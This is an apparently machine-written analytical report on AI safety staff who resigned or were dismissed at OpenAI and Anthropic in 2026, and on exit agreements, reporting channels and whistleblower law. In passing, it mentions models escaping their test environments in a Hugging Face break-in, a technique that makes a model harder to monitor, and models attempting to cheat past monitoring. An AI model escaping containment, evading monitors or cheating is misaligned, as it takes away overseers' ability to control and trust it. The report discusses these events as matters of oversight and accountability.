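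Another reason to stay is that current employees are more believable on some subjects. Paddo argued that Coxon's thread spread because people inside the company confirmed it. Hubinger could say that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and nobody could dismiss him as a bitter former employee. This works only at a company that tolerates such remarks, and the remarks can make the company look worse. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation (*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). If an employee believes their industry has a 10% chance of killing everyone, outsiders will want a better reason for staying than that the company is doing its best.

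### What would settle the argument

Whether safety staff should stay depends largely on whether they change what their companies do. A lab could publish how often its safety staff asked to delay or alter a training run or a release, and what managers decided. If managers usually agreed, staff would have a strong reason to stay, but if managers regularly overruled the requests, Bengio would have the better case.

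After Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in 2024, the company closed their team but kept releasing models. That suggests departures can reduce safety work without slowing a lab down, though the team was already short of computing power before they left. However, METR was working inside Anthropic by November. If its evaluators publish findings Anthropic would have preferred to keep quiet, and the company changes course as a result, Benton may be able to do more from outside than he could on the safety team.

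Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run would count in favour of staying if the company's own researchers persuaded Amodei, and in favour of resigning publicly if the public reaction to Coxon drove the decision. The internal discussions might show which mattered more.

This evidence would matter less to someone in Coxon's old job. Safety researchers have to weigh the protection they provide against the help they give the company, but a pretraining researcher's daily work makes the next model more capable, however worried they are about it.

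## David Robinson's resignation and the dismissed safety researchers at OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI less than four weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and explained why in an essay that The Atlantic published on October 3, 2026. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. Two days earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs, and OpenAI denies that it punished them for raising concerns. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute.

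### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson had been at OpenAI for three and a half years, which made him one of its longest-serving employees. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), so his job had included explaining the company's safety work to the public.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach the company calls iterative deployment, in which it looks for problems and improves its guardrails in response. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), on the news site Bot Mutiny, reproduces these passages from TechCrunch's coverage. His main example was the Hugging Face break-in. The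 News International reported that he also asked readers to imagine AI agents that behave like ransomware gangs, never sleep and lock up hospitals.

Robinson wanted AI companies to operate "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't lead to disaster. He wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe, though he could have missed some in a company of thousands. This is his most practical criticism, because OpenAI could start hiring such people immediately.

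He thought new rules and laws would not be enough unless the companies' culture also changed. He also concluded that much of the pressure for safety has to come "from outside the company". The two ideas are compatible if outside pressure, such as audits or the threat of lawsuits, gives managers a reason to change how people work.

Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for such changes, but wrote that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider them. This weakens the usual argument for staying, since safety staff have little influence if they spend all their time preparing the next launch. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told Wired that summer, in a remark quoted by Gizmodo, that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

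### OpenAI's reply and the case for iterative deployment

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." That week OpenAI had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's safety tests. The cancellation was costly and is good evidence that the tests can stop a release, but it also fits Robinson's description of a company that finds problems and then responds to them.

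Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had made the broader case for learning from experience in May 2024, in reply to Jan Leike's complaint about "shiny products". They wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching artificial general intelligence, and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

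That argument somewhat weakens the nuclear comparison. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave before they build it, but Jakub Pachocki describes a large training run as an experiment. The aviation industry also learned many of its safety rules from crashes. A lab that tried to plan for every danger in advance would probably miss some that it could have found by testing a weaker model.

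However, guarding against the failures Robinson cited did not require a theory of how AI thinks. In the Hugging Face case, a single flaw in one server let the models out, and during the September escape the automatic shutdown failed. A second, independent barrier or shutdown might have contained either incident. Engineers in other dangerous industries add backups because they expect individual parts to fail.

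Both incidents also happened before release. Iterative deployment is a reason to give the public access gradually, so that problems appear while they are still small. It is a much weaker defence of loose security inside a lab, where a company may be running models it considers too dangerous to sell.

Whether trial and error is still acceptable depends on how fast failures become rarer and how fast they become more harmful. If each round of fixes halved the number of serious failures, but more capable agents made each failure three times as damaging, total harm would rise by half. If each failure became only one and a half times as damaging, total harm would fall by a quarter. OpenAI has not published figures showing which case is closer to the truth, and Robinson gave none.

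Robinson published his essay outside OpenAI, and although he had hired a public relations firm, he wrote that "the decision to speak out is mine alone." OpenAI did not endorse his criticism. It had already paused training of its most capable models, so the pause can't have been a response to him, and it resumed training about three weeks after the essay appeared. Robinson gave up his job and said what he wanted to change, so his departure was clearly a protest about how carefully and how fast OpenAI works. He did not ask it to stop developing AI.

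### What OpenAI alleges and what the researchers say

The dismissed researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, OpenAI accused them of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, October 1). Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* that, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources, the researchers had shared confidential information with a third-party AI safety organisation. OpenAI has not named the organisation.

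A week later, the three replied in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), is the most detailed source, and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) is the best press account of both sides. The reasons in the table come from the researchers because OpenAI has not published any for the individual cases.

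| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still being written |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it |
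| Balesni | Worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor | He has not described a specific reason | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting, not in writing, why he was fired, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Wang said both inboxes appeared together on her screen and that she opened a sensitive email by accident. She told the executive within minutes. Balesni believed that senior people at OpenAI, including board members, supported his work with other companies. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

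They also denied leaking details to The Information for its September 1 article about a technique behind Astra that could make the model harder to monitor. They wrote that they had no motive, since the article had undermined their efforts to persuade companies to limit such techniques. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI defended the dismissals on October 9, saying an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It called the researchers' conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their contributions and told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken or how it protects employees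 who raise concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

### What is still unknown

The public does not know what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, who received it, who decided to dismiss them, or whether their cases are connected. Sharing too much with an evaluator and opening an executive's email are different kinds of breach, but OpenAI has described the three together as showing a "pattern of misconduct".

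Reports differ on whether communication with METR played a part in the dismissals. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that such sharing was part of the complaint. But Forlini reported that OpenAI had not linked the dismissals to communication with METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

The timing gives some reason for suspicion. All three had posted on X in September about safety or the need to pace development. Wang wrote that it was "hard to overstate" how dangerous it was to speed towards recursive self-improvement. Korbak wrote that he was "very happy that I'm allowed to say" he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and he lost his job within three weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) collects these posts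 and notes that, two days before the dismissals became public, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside employees' warnings.

But many of their colleagues had expressed similar concerns. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The company had endorsed it, and Altman had called for pacing in September. The researchers' support for slowing down therefore probably doesn't explain by itself why OpenAI dismissed them. The company may have objected to something narrower, such as close work with outsiders who could criticise it, or it may have found a real breach that it refuses to describe.

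Some of the disputed facts would be easy for an independent investigator to check. If Wang's account is accurate, there should be requests in the IT department's system and a message to the executive. METR should have copies of the messages Korbak sent. An investigator could compare them with the rules in force at the time and ask whether OpenAI had tolerated similar messages from other staff.

Politicians have been less patient. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said almost immediately that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers", although nobody outside the company knew what the three had disclosed. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep the company's training pause in place until independent oversight existed. OpenAI had already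 resumed frontier training by the time that report appeared on October 31.

### The dismissals of April 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, The Information reported that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months earlier. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two men had allegedly leaked.

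Aschenbrenner later said he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with the board after a serious security incident. By his account, the company reprimanded him for going to the board and, in his view, then looked for a reason to dismiss him. He said the supposed leak contained no confidential information and was normal by OpenAI's standards. He had also refused to sign the November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return.

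In both cases, OpenAI investigated in private and accused safety staff of mishandling information without saying publicly what the information was. Aschenbrenner and the researchers dismissed in 2026 all said they had followed the company's normal practice. OpenAI's written rules may be stricter than its everyday practice, which would let managers overlook a breach by one employee and punish the same breach by another. However, the dismissed employees have an obvious reason to say that what they did was common.

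By 2026, OpenAI had also promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. That access is less useful if staff are afraid to talk to the evaluators. The researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for limiting METR's access. The internal memo said OpenAI agreed with their recommendations, which included keeping its commitment to embedded auditors.

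Outsiders would need to know how many employees OpenAI dismisses for mishandling information, and which teams they come from, to judge whether it treats safety staff more harshly. Five known cases over two and a half years are too few to establish a pattern, and they may overrepresent safety researchers, whose dismissals attract more press coverage than those of salespeople.

### Criticism, internal reporting and leaking

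Suppose a researcher at an AI company discovers that the company's monitoring system misses half of a model's attempts to cheat. Posting that the company is moving too fast is criticism and reveals no secrets. Sending the test results to a manager, a safety committee or the board is internal reporting, because those people are entitled to see them. Giving the results to a journalist without permission is leaking, even if they are correct and the public would benefit from knowing them. The law sometimes protects people who do this.

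Work with an outside evaluator is harder to classify, because a company can authorise the relationship without authorising every message. Korbak may have sent METR something his job did not allow, or OpenAI may have later objected to a kind of contact it had previously accepted. The researchers wrote that if conduct considered normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is."

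OpenAI has good reasons to keep secrets. Rivals could use leaked research to build stronger models sooner, which would make pacing harder. A company that can't trust its staff to follow procedures may be less willing to share sensitive material with evaluators.

Even a fair confidentiality rule affects safety staff more than most of their colleagues, because their work requires more contact with outsiders. If one in every 1,000 messages to outside groups accidentally broke the rule, an engineer who sent two messages a month to such groups would have about a 2.4% chance of at least one breach in a year. A safety researcher who sent 40 a month would have about a 38% chance. Even if the company applied the rule identically to both, it would be far more likely to have grounds for dismissing the safety researcher.

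A confidentiality rule also limits the criticism that staff can make safely. They can say that monitoring is getting worse, but the numbers that would convince a sceptic are usually confidential. Those who want to keep their jobs will tend to avoid specifics, and the company can then dismiss their warnings as vague. If the company fires an employee, it can again cite confidentiality and refuse to explain why, so colleagues can't tell a justified dismissal from retaliation. Wang thought the message to those who remained was that they "could be next, without being told why."

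Clear rules would reduce this problem. The letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. An independent review of any dismissal of safety staff would also help, because the reviewer could see the confidential material and say publicly whether the company had acted fairly.

### Joshua Achiam's post about the subpoenas

Joshua Achiam criticised OpenAI publicly in October 2025 and kept his job. He led its mission alignment team, which OpenAI had created a year earlier to promote its stated aim of making AI benefit all of humanity. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, the company had subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of them, Encode, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home with a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53, the California AI safety law.

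Achiam replied on X that he was speaking "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" and that the subpoenas didn't "seem great". He warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoenas, saying that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode.

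Achiam criticised OpenAI's treatment of its opponents, not the speed of its research. He named a specific action that was already public, so he did not need to reveal anything confidential. There is no sign that OpenAI approved the post, and it did not adopt his view.

About four months later OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and resigned in the summer of 2026. There is no evidence that the post led to either change. The new title could have been a promotion or a polite way to move him aside. He kept a senior role for at least several months after criticising his employer by name, which lends some support to OpenAI's claim that it tolerates dissent.

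It is much harder to establish whether Korbak, Wang and Balesni lost their jobs for speaking out. OpenAI may have dismissed them for a real breach, or it may have used the breach as a pretext, possibly because of their September posts. Their colleagues have to decide what to say in public without knowing which it was.

### Other safety departures in 2026

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left within days of Achiam. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year in the job. Neither Gizmodo nor Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* quoted any of the four on their reasons, so these reports give no basis for counting them as opponents of OpenAI's pace. Gizmodo compared safety leadership at the company to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers, but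 acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that Heidecke's exit was part of an effort to speed up product launches.

Senior people were also leaving other parts of the company. Axios reported that the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer left in the same week that August, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, had stepped down after taking medical leave. One of Axios' sources, who may have wanted to make the company look good, called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

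Ordinary turnover can also produce a long list of departures. If a company had 20 senior safety staff who stayed two years on average, about ten would leave every year, or three or four every four months, even without any dispute.

Even a resignation that is clearly a protest may have nothing to do with speed. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI in February and explained why in the New York Times. According to Tech Brew (2026), she objected to advertising in ChatGPT and compared the company's direction to Facebook's.

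The turnover may have made OpenAI less safe, whatever the reasons for it. Axios cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the company's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation when those models escaped their test environments. Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, took over Heidecke's teams, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Both had to learn new jobs while, according to Chen, the demands on safety work were still increasing.

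## Exit agreements, the Right to Warn letter and company reporting channels

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the threat after Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on governance and safety, declined to sign and said so publicly. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta can now report concerns through internal channels, but these mostly deal with rule violations, and an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast may have none to report.

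### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity that vested, or became theirs to keep, in stages. When employees left, the company presented them with an agreement that contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date and forbade signers to reveal that the agreement existed. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper saw a copy and wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), that people who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

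The secrecy hid the other terms from the public. Former employees could not warn their colleagues, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was content or had been silenced. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report dangers at AI companies, traces the practice to 2017 in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. The case study cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements.

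Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI, focusing on forecasting, before resigning in April 2024. On May 11 he confirmed on the forum LessWrong that he had not signed the exit agreement, and that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. At the lower figure, losing it would have left the family with about $300,000 of their roughly $2 million.

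He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he did not yet know what he would say. Refusing to sign left him free to call OpenAI irresponsible, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had accepted when he joined, so he could not publish internal test results as evidence.

Piper's report appeared on May 17, the same day as Jan Leike's resignation thread. The next day Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. According to AIWI, Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the terms. Altman was responsible for the documents even if he signed them without reading closely.

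In *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, Getahun also reported Altman's assurance that the company had never enforced the provision. That is weak evidence that the provision did no harm, because a company has no need to carry out its threat if nearly everyone signs and keeps quiet.

### The release of former staff

On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo should therefore have kept his shares, although he forfeited them according to some accounts. OpenAI also removed the clause from its standard exit agreement and released past signers from it, except where the company and the employee had each promised not to criticise the other.

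It is unclear how many people this exception covers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI Fallout*, pointed out that anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so. AIWI found only five people who had publicly confirmed their release, but most of the others had no particular reason to announce it.

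In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's agreements with workers. They alleged that the agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators, and required them to give up their right to government whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar staff from talking to regulators. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements that month. The SEC has not announced any action.

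Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too, in its standard severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, then its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June 1. He added that people who had already signed could disclose that they had, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses. Anthropic began the change two weeks after Piper's report, but explained it publicly only after people started asking about its contracts.

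### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections concentrate on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Do not ban criticism of the company over risks, or punish it by interfering with vested pay.
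2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers offered something in return. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, they accepted that staff should use it before going public.

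Eleven of the letter's 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and four other former OpenAI employees signed by name, as did Ramana Kumar, formerly of DeepMind. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name, and all four signers still at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* with their employer's support.

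OpenAI had conceded most of the point about non-disparagement before the letter appeared. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) helps show what has happened since. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, rated each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. It gave 0 where it found no information, so a low score can mean that the policy is bad or that the company hasn't disclosed it.

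Anthropic and Google scored 9, OpenAI 7 and Meta 0 on whether their agreements explicitly allow staff to report safety concerns. Meta has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her book is not about the pace of AI, but the case is relevant to any Meta researcher thinking of leaving with a warning.

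Companies have only partly adopted the proposal for anonymous reporting. OpenAI introduced its anonymous Integrity Line, which its Compliance team manages, in April 2024, before the letter. The signers wanted verifiable anonymity, but OpenAI only assures staff that it can't see data that would identify them. Its policy protects reports to government bodies but does not mention independent safety organisations, and the Future of Life Institute gave it 0 for protecting reports to such organisations. This gap matters more after the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR.

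Companies' support for open criticism is easier to judge from what they do than from what they say. Evan Hubinger criticised Anthropic publicly and kept his job, and Shengjia Zhao signed a petition that Meta would not endorse. A DeepMind engineer has brought a UK tribunal claim alleging that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

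The companies have resisted the fourth principle most. OpenAI (2026) says in a statement accompanying its policy that revealing trade secrets is still forbidden, except in disclosures the law protects. It told the Future of Life Institute that it fully protected disclosures to outsiders, a category that included accredited journalists, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. The institute gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 for protecting public disclosure, and gave Anthropic and Meta 0. Google scored 10 but has not published the policy that would let its staff check this.

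### The reporting channels in 2026

OpenAI has published the most complete policy. The January 2026 version of its Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026) separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the narrower policy that Anthropic published in December 2025 and has since updated. Google DeepMind and Meta keep their full policies private, so outsiders know about them mostly from the Index and the companies' codes of conduct.

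| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Full policy | Only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Only Google's Code of Conduct | Only a summary in its Code of Conduct |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and other service providers | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Employees and the extended workforce | All Meta personnel |
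| Subjects | Misconduct and any good-faith AI safety concern | Suspected breaches of the scaling policy | Concerns under the Code of Conduct | General complaints; a planned AI protocol adds framework breaches and catastrophic dangers |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way contact | Yes, through an outside provider | No two-way anonymous system found | Yes, under the planned AI protocol |
| Who receives them | Compliance, which may involve senior leaders or a board committee | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the officer is the subject | Not public for AI risks | Governance staff, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk |
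| Follow-up | Misconduct: reply within 2 business days, update within 30 days | No deadlines found | Limited information on deadlines | No deadlines found |

All four companies prohibit retaliation. OpenAI may also contact people 30 to 45 days after it closes some types of cases, including retaliation complaints, to ask whether they have faced retaliation. Under its policy, the deadlines in the table apply only to misconduct reports. OpenAI tells people who report an AI safety concern when the review has ended, but it doesn't commit to a deadline for finishing it.

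At Anthropic, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan held that post when the policy came out, so a complaint about the research could go to one of its leaders. Meta's planned protocol has a similar conflict of interest because its chief AI officer would receive complaints about the company's AI. The director of alignment and risk would also receive them. Summer Yue held that post when signing the July petition, so at least one recipient might be sympathetic.

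In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received the recommendations. AIWI still found no right of appeal and no assurance that the Compliance team was independent of executives. It also warned that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable unless a law backs it.

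### Can staff complain that development is too fast?

A researcher might believe that their company is training new models faster than anyone can learn to monitor them, even if the company has followed its safety framework and broken no law.

The researcher could report this at OpenAI, whose policy covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm. The policy's examples include gaps in alignment work and "emerging risk from new model capabilities". It protects the researcher from retaliation if they reasonably believe that the concern needs more attention.

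Compliance would then ask whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. It could take the concern to senior leaders, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It could also conclude that speed was a business decision that the appropriate people had already made. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation and tells staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

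That is a reasonable rule for a complaints office, which can't run the research programme, but it would let OpenAI close the complaint without reconsidering its pace of development. The researcher would at least have created a record, and might have raised the concern with directors who had not heard it.

Anthropic's published policy would be less useful to this researcher, because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer would have had nothing to investigate in Jacob Coxon's general objection to the race, for example. The February 2026 revision removed the promise to pause, which probably narrowed the channel further, because training a more powerful model before the safeguards are ready might no longer count as a breach.

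An employee who saw Anthropic ignore the new 14-day wait might also have no breach to report, because the wait is not in the scaling policy. Anthropic has a broader internal policy covering violations of law, company policies and its standards. That policy might apply, but its text is not public.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said they accept reports of credible safety concerns even when these may not violate a specific policy. The institute also gave all four companies full marks for protecting reports of inadequate risk management, including pressure to release a model despite worrying risks. Such reports come close to complaints about pace, but the category fits a dispute over one launch better than an objection to the speed of the whole research programme. Only OpenAI has published wording that clearly covers both kinds of complaint.

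### Whether staff know and trust the channels

The institute's overall ratings put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost level.

| Area, scored out of 10 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and access | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection of reporters | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Monitoring of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI safety provisions | 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
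| Overall | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The small differences among the top ratings mean little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way contact, although OpenAI's policy describes exactly that. Changing this score to 10 would raise OpenAI's overall rating to about 5.6. Google's rating depends heavily on its own survey answers from 2025, which Google said had not changed. Neither staff nor outsiders can compare those answers with a published text.

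In the row on monitoring, Meta earned its points for training staff, and no company scored for measuring how well its reporting system worked. A company could publish how many reports it received, how many were anonymous and how many reporters later complained of retaliation. Without such figures, an unused hotline could mean that staff have few concerns or that they are afraid to use it.

AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that many of the current and former employees and contractors AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspected that reporting would be useless or even a trap. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal reporting.

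AIWI gives no sample size for this research, and people with bad experiences are more likely to talk to a whistleblower charity. The findings therefore show that some staff distrust the channels, but not how many. A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, covers what employees at six AI developers know about reporting and what stops them from speaking. It includes questions that only real employees should be able to answer, to screen out impostors. It collects no IP addresses, every question is optional, and respondents need not name their employer. These precautions should encourage honesty but make it harder to compare companies.

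*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, 2026) describes an interview study outside the frontier labs. Engineers in technology, finance and other industries could readily identify ethical risks but often lacked the authority and incentives to act on them. A reporting channel is of little use to employees who expect nobody to act on what they report.

AIWI has also collected 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of people raising concerns at AI and large technology companies. It concluded that anonymous disclosure, often through journalists, was "now far outpacing public disclosure". These cases can't show that internal channels usually fail, because the collection would never include a concern that a company quietly resolved.

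Figures from other industries suggest that employees have some reason to fear reporting internally. AIWI cites SEC data in which about 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, but people who had done so made up 95% of documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group, those who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not, but the groups differ, so this is only a rough indication. Managers are also more likely to know who complained when the complaint starts inside the company.

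AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told the newsletter Transformer that an AI company had sent a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for published policies, but he did not name the company (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

### Shares and the cost of speaking

OpenAI's old exit agreement threatened vested equity, but a dismissed employee can also lose unvested shares. A hypothetical employee with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would have $1.5 million vested and $2.5 million unvested after 18 months. The old agreement put the $1.5 million at risk. OpenAI backed down in 2024, so that part is no longer at risk, but the employee would still lose the other $2.5 million if dismissed. If the share price had tripled since the grant, the loss would be $7.5 million.

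The Right to Warn letter did not address this loss, because its protection for pay covered only vested benefits. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. Transformer noted that the prospect of losing large future payouts may deter them from speaking out, regardless of the reporting policy. The risks are different for someone who has already decided to resign. Coxon, for example, had no vested Anthropic shares that anyone could threaten after the resignation.

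Vested shares in a private company can also keep people quiet, because the owner usually can't sell them on an open market. Staff often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, and the company may control who takes part. A former employee with valuable shares they can't sell has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, just as a planned sale gave OpenAI staff a reason to want stability in November 2023.

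A stock-market listing weakens that hold. Once any waiting period ends, employees can sell vested shares without relying on the company to arrange a sale, and some will become rich enough to give up their remaining equity. Before then, however, a listing gives staff a strong reason to avoid anything that might lower the share price. This pressure did not silence everyone, since Hubinger's warning in September came while Anthropic was preparing to go public.

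Employees of Google and Meta have long been able to sell their vested shares on the stock market, yet fewer of them signed the July petition than employees of OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta did not endorse the petition, which may have influenced their employees more than the ability to sell shares did. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 offers a better comparison, because it will follow the same employees from a time when they cannot freely sell their shares to a time when they can. If more of them criticise the company or resign with warnings once they can sell, that would suggest some had stayed quiet for financial reasons.

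## Laws that protect, or do not protect, staff who speak out

A researcher in California who posts that their company is building AI too fast has little legal protection, even if the warning turns out to be right. Whistleblower laws protect people who report wrongdoing, or sometimes a specific danger, to someone with the power to deal with it. "We are moving too fast" is usually a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and no US law limits the speed of AI development.

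In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether existing law would have protected that employee. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about danger, but only from government employees. Federal protections for private-sector staff mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud, and most state laws cover only reports of lawbreaking.

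### Who can use California's SB 53

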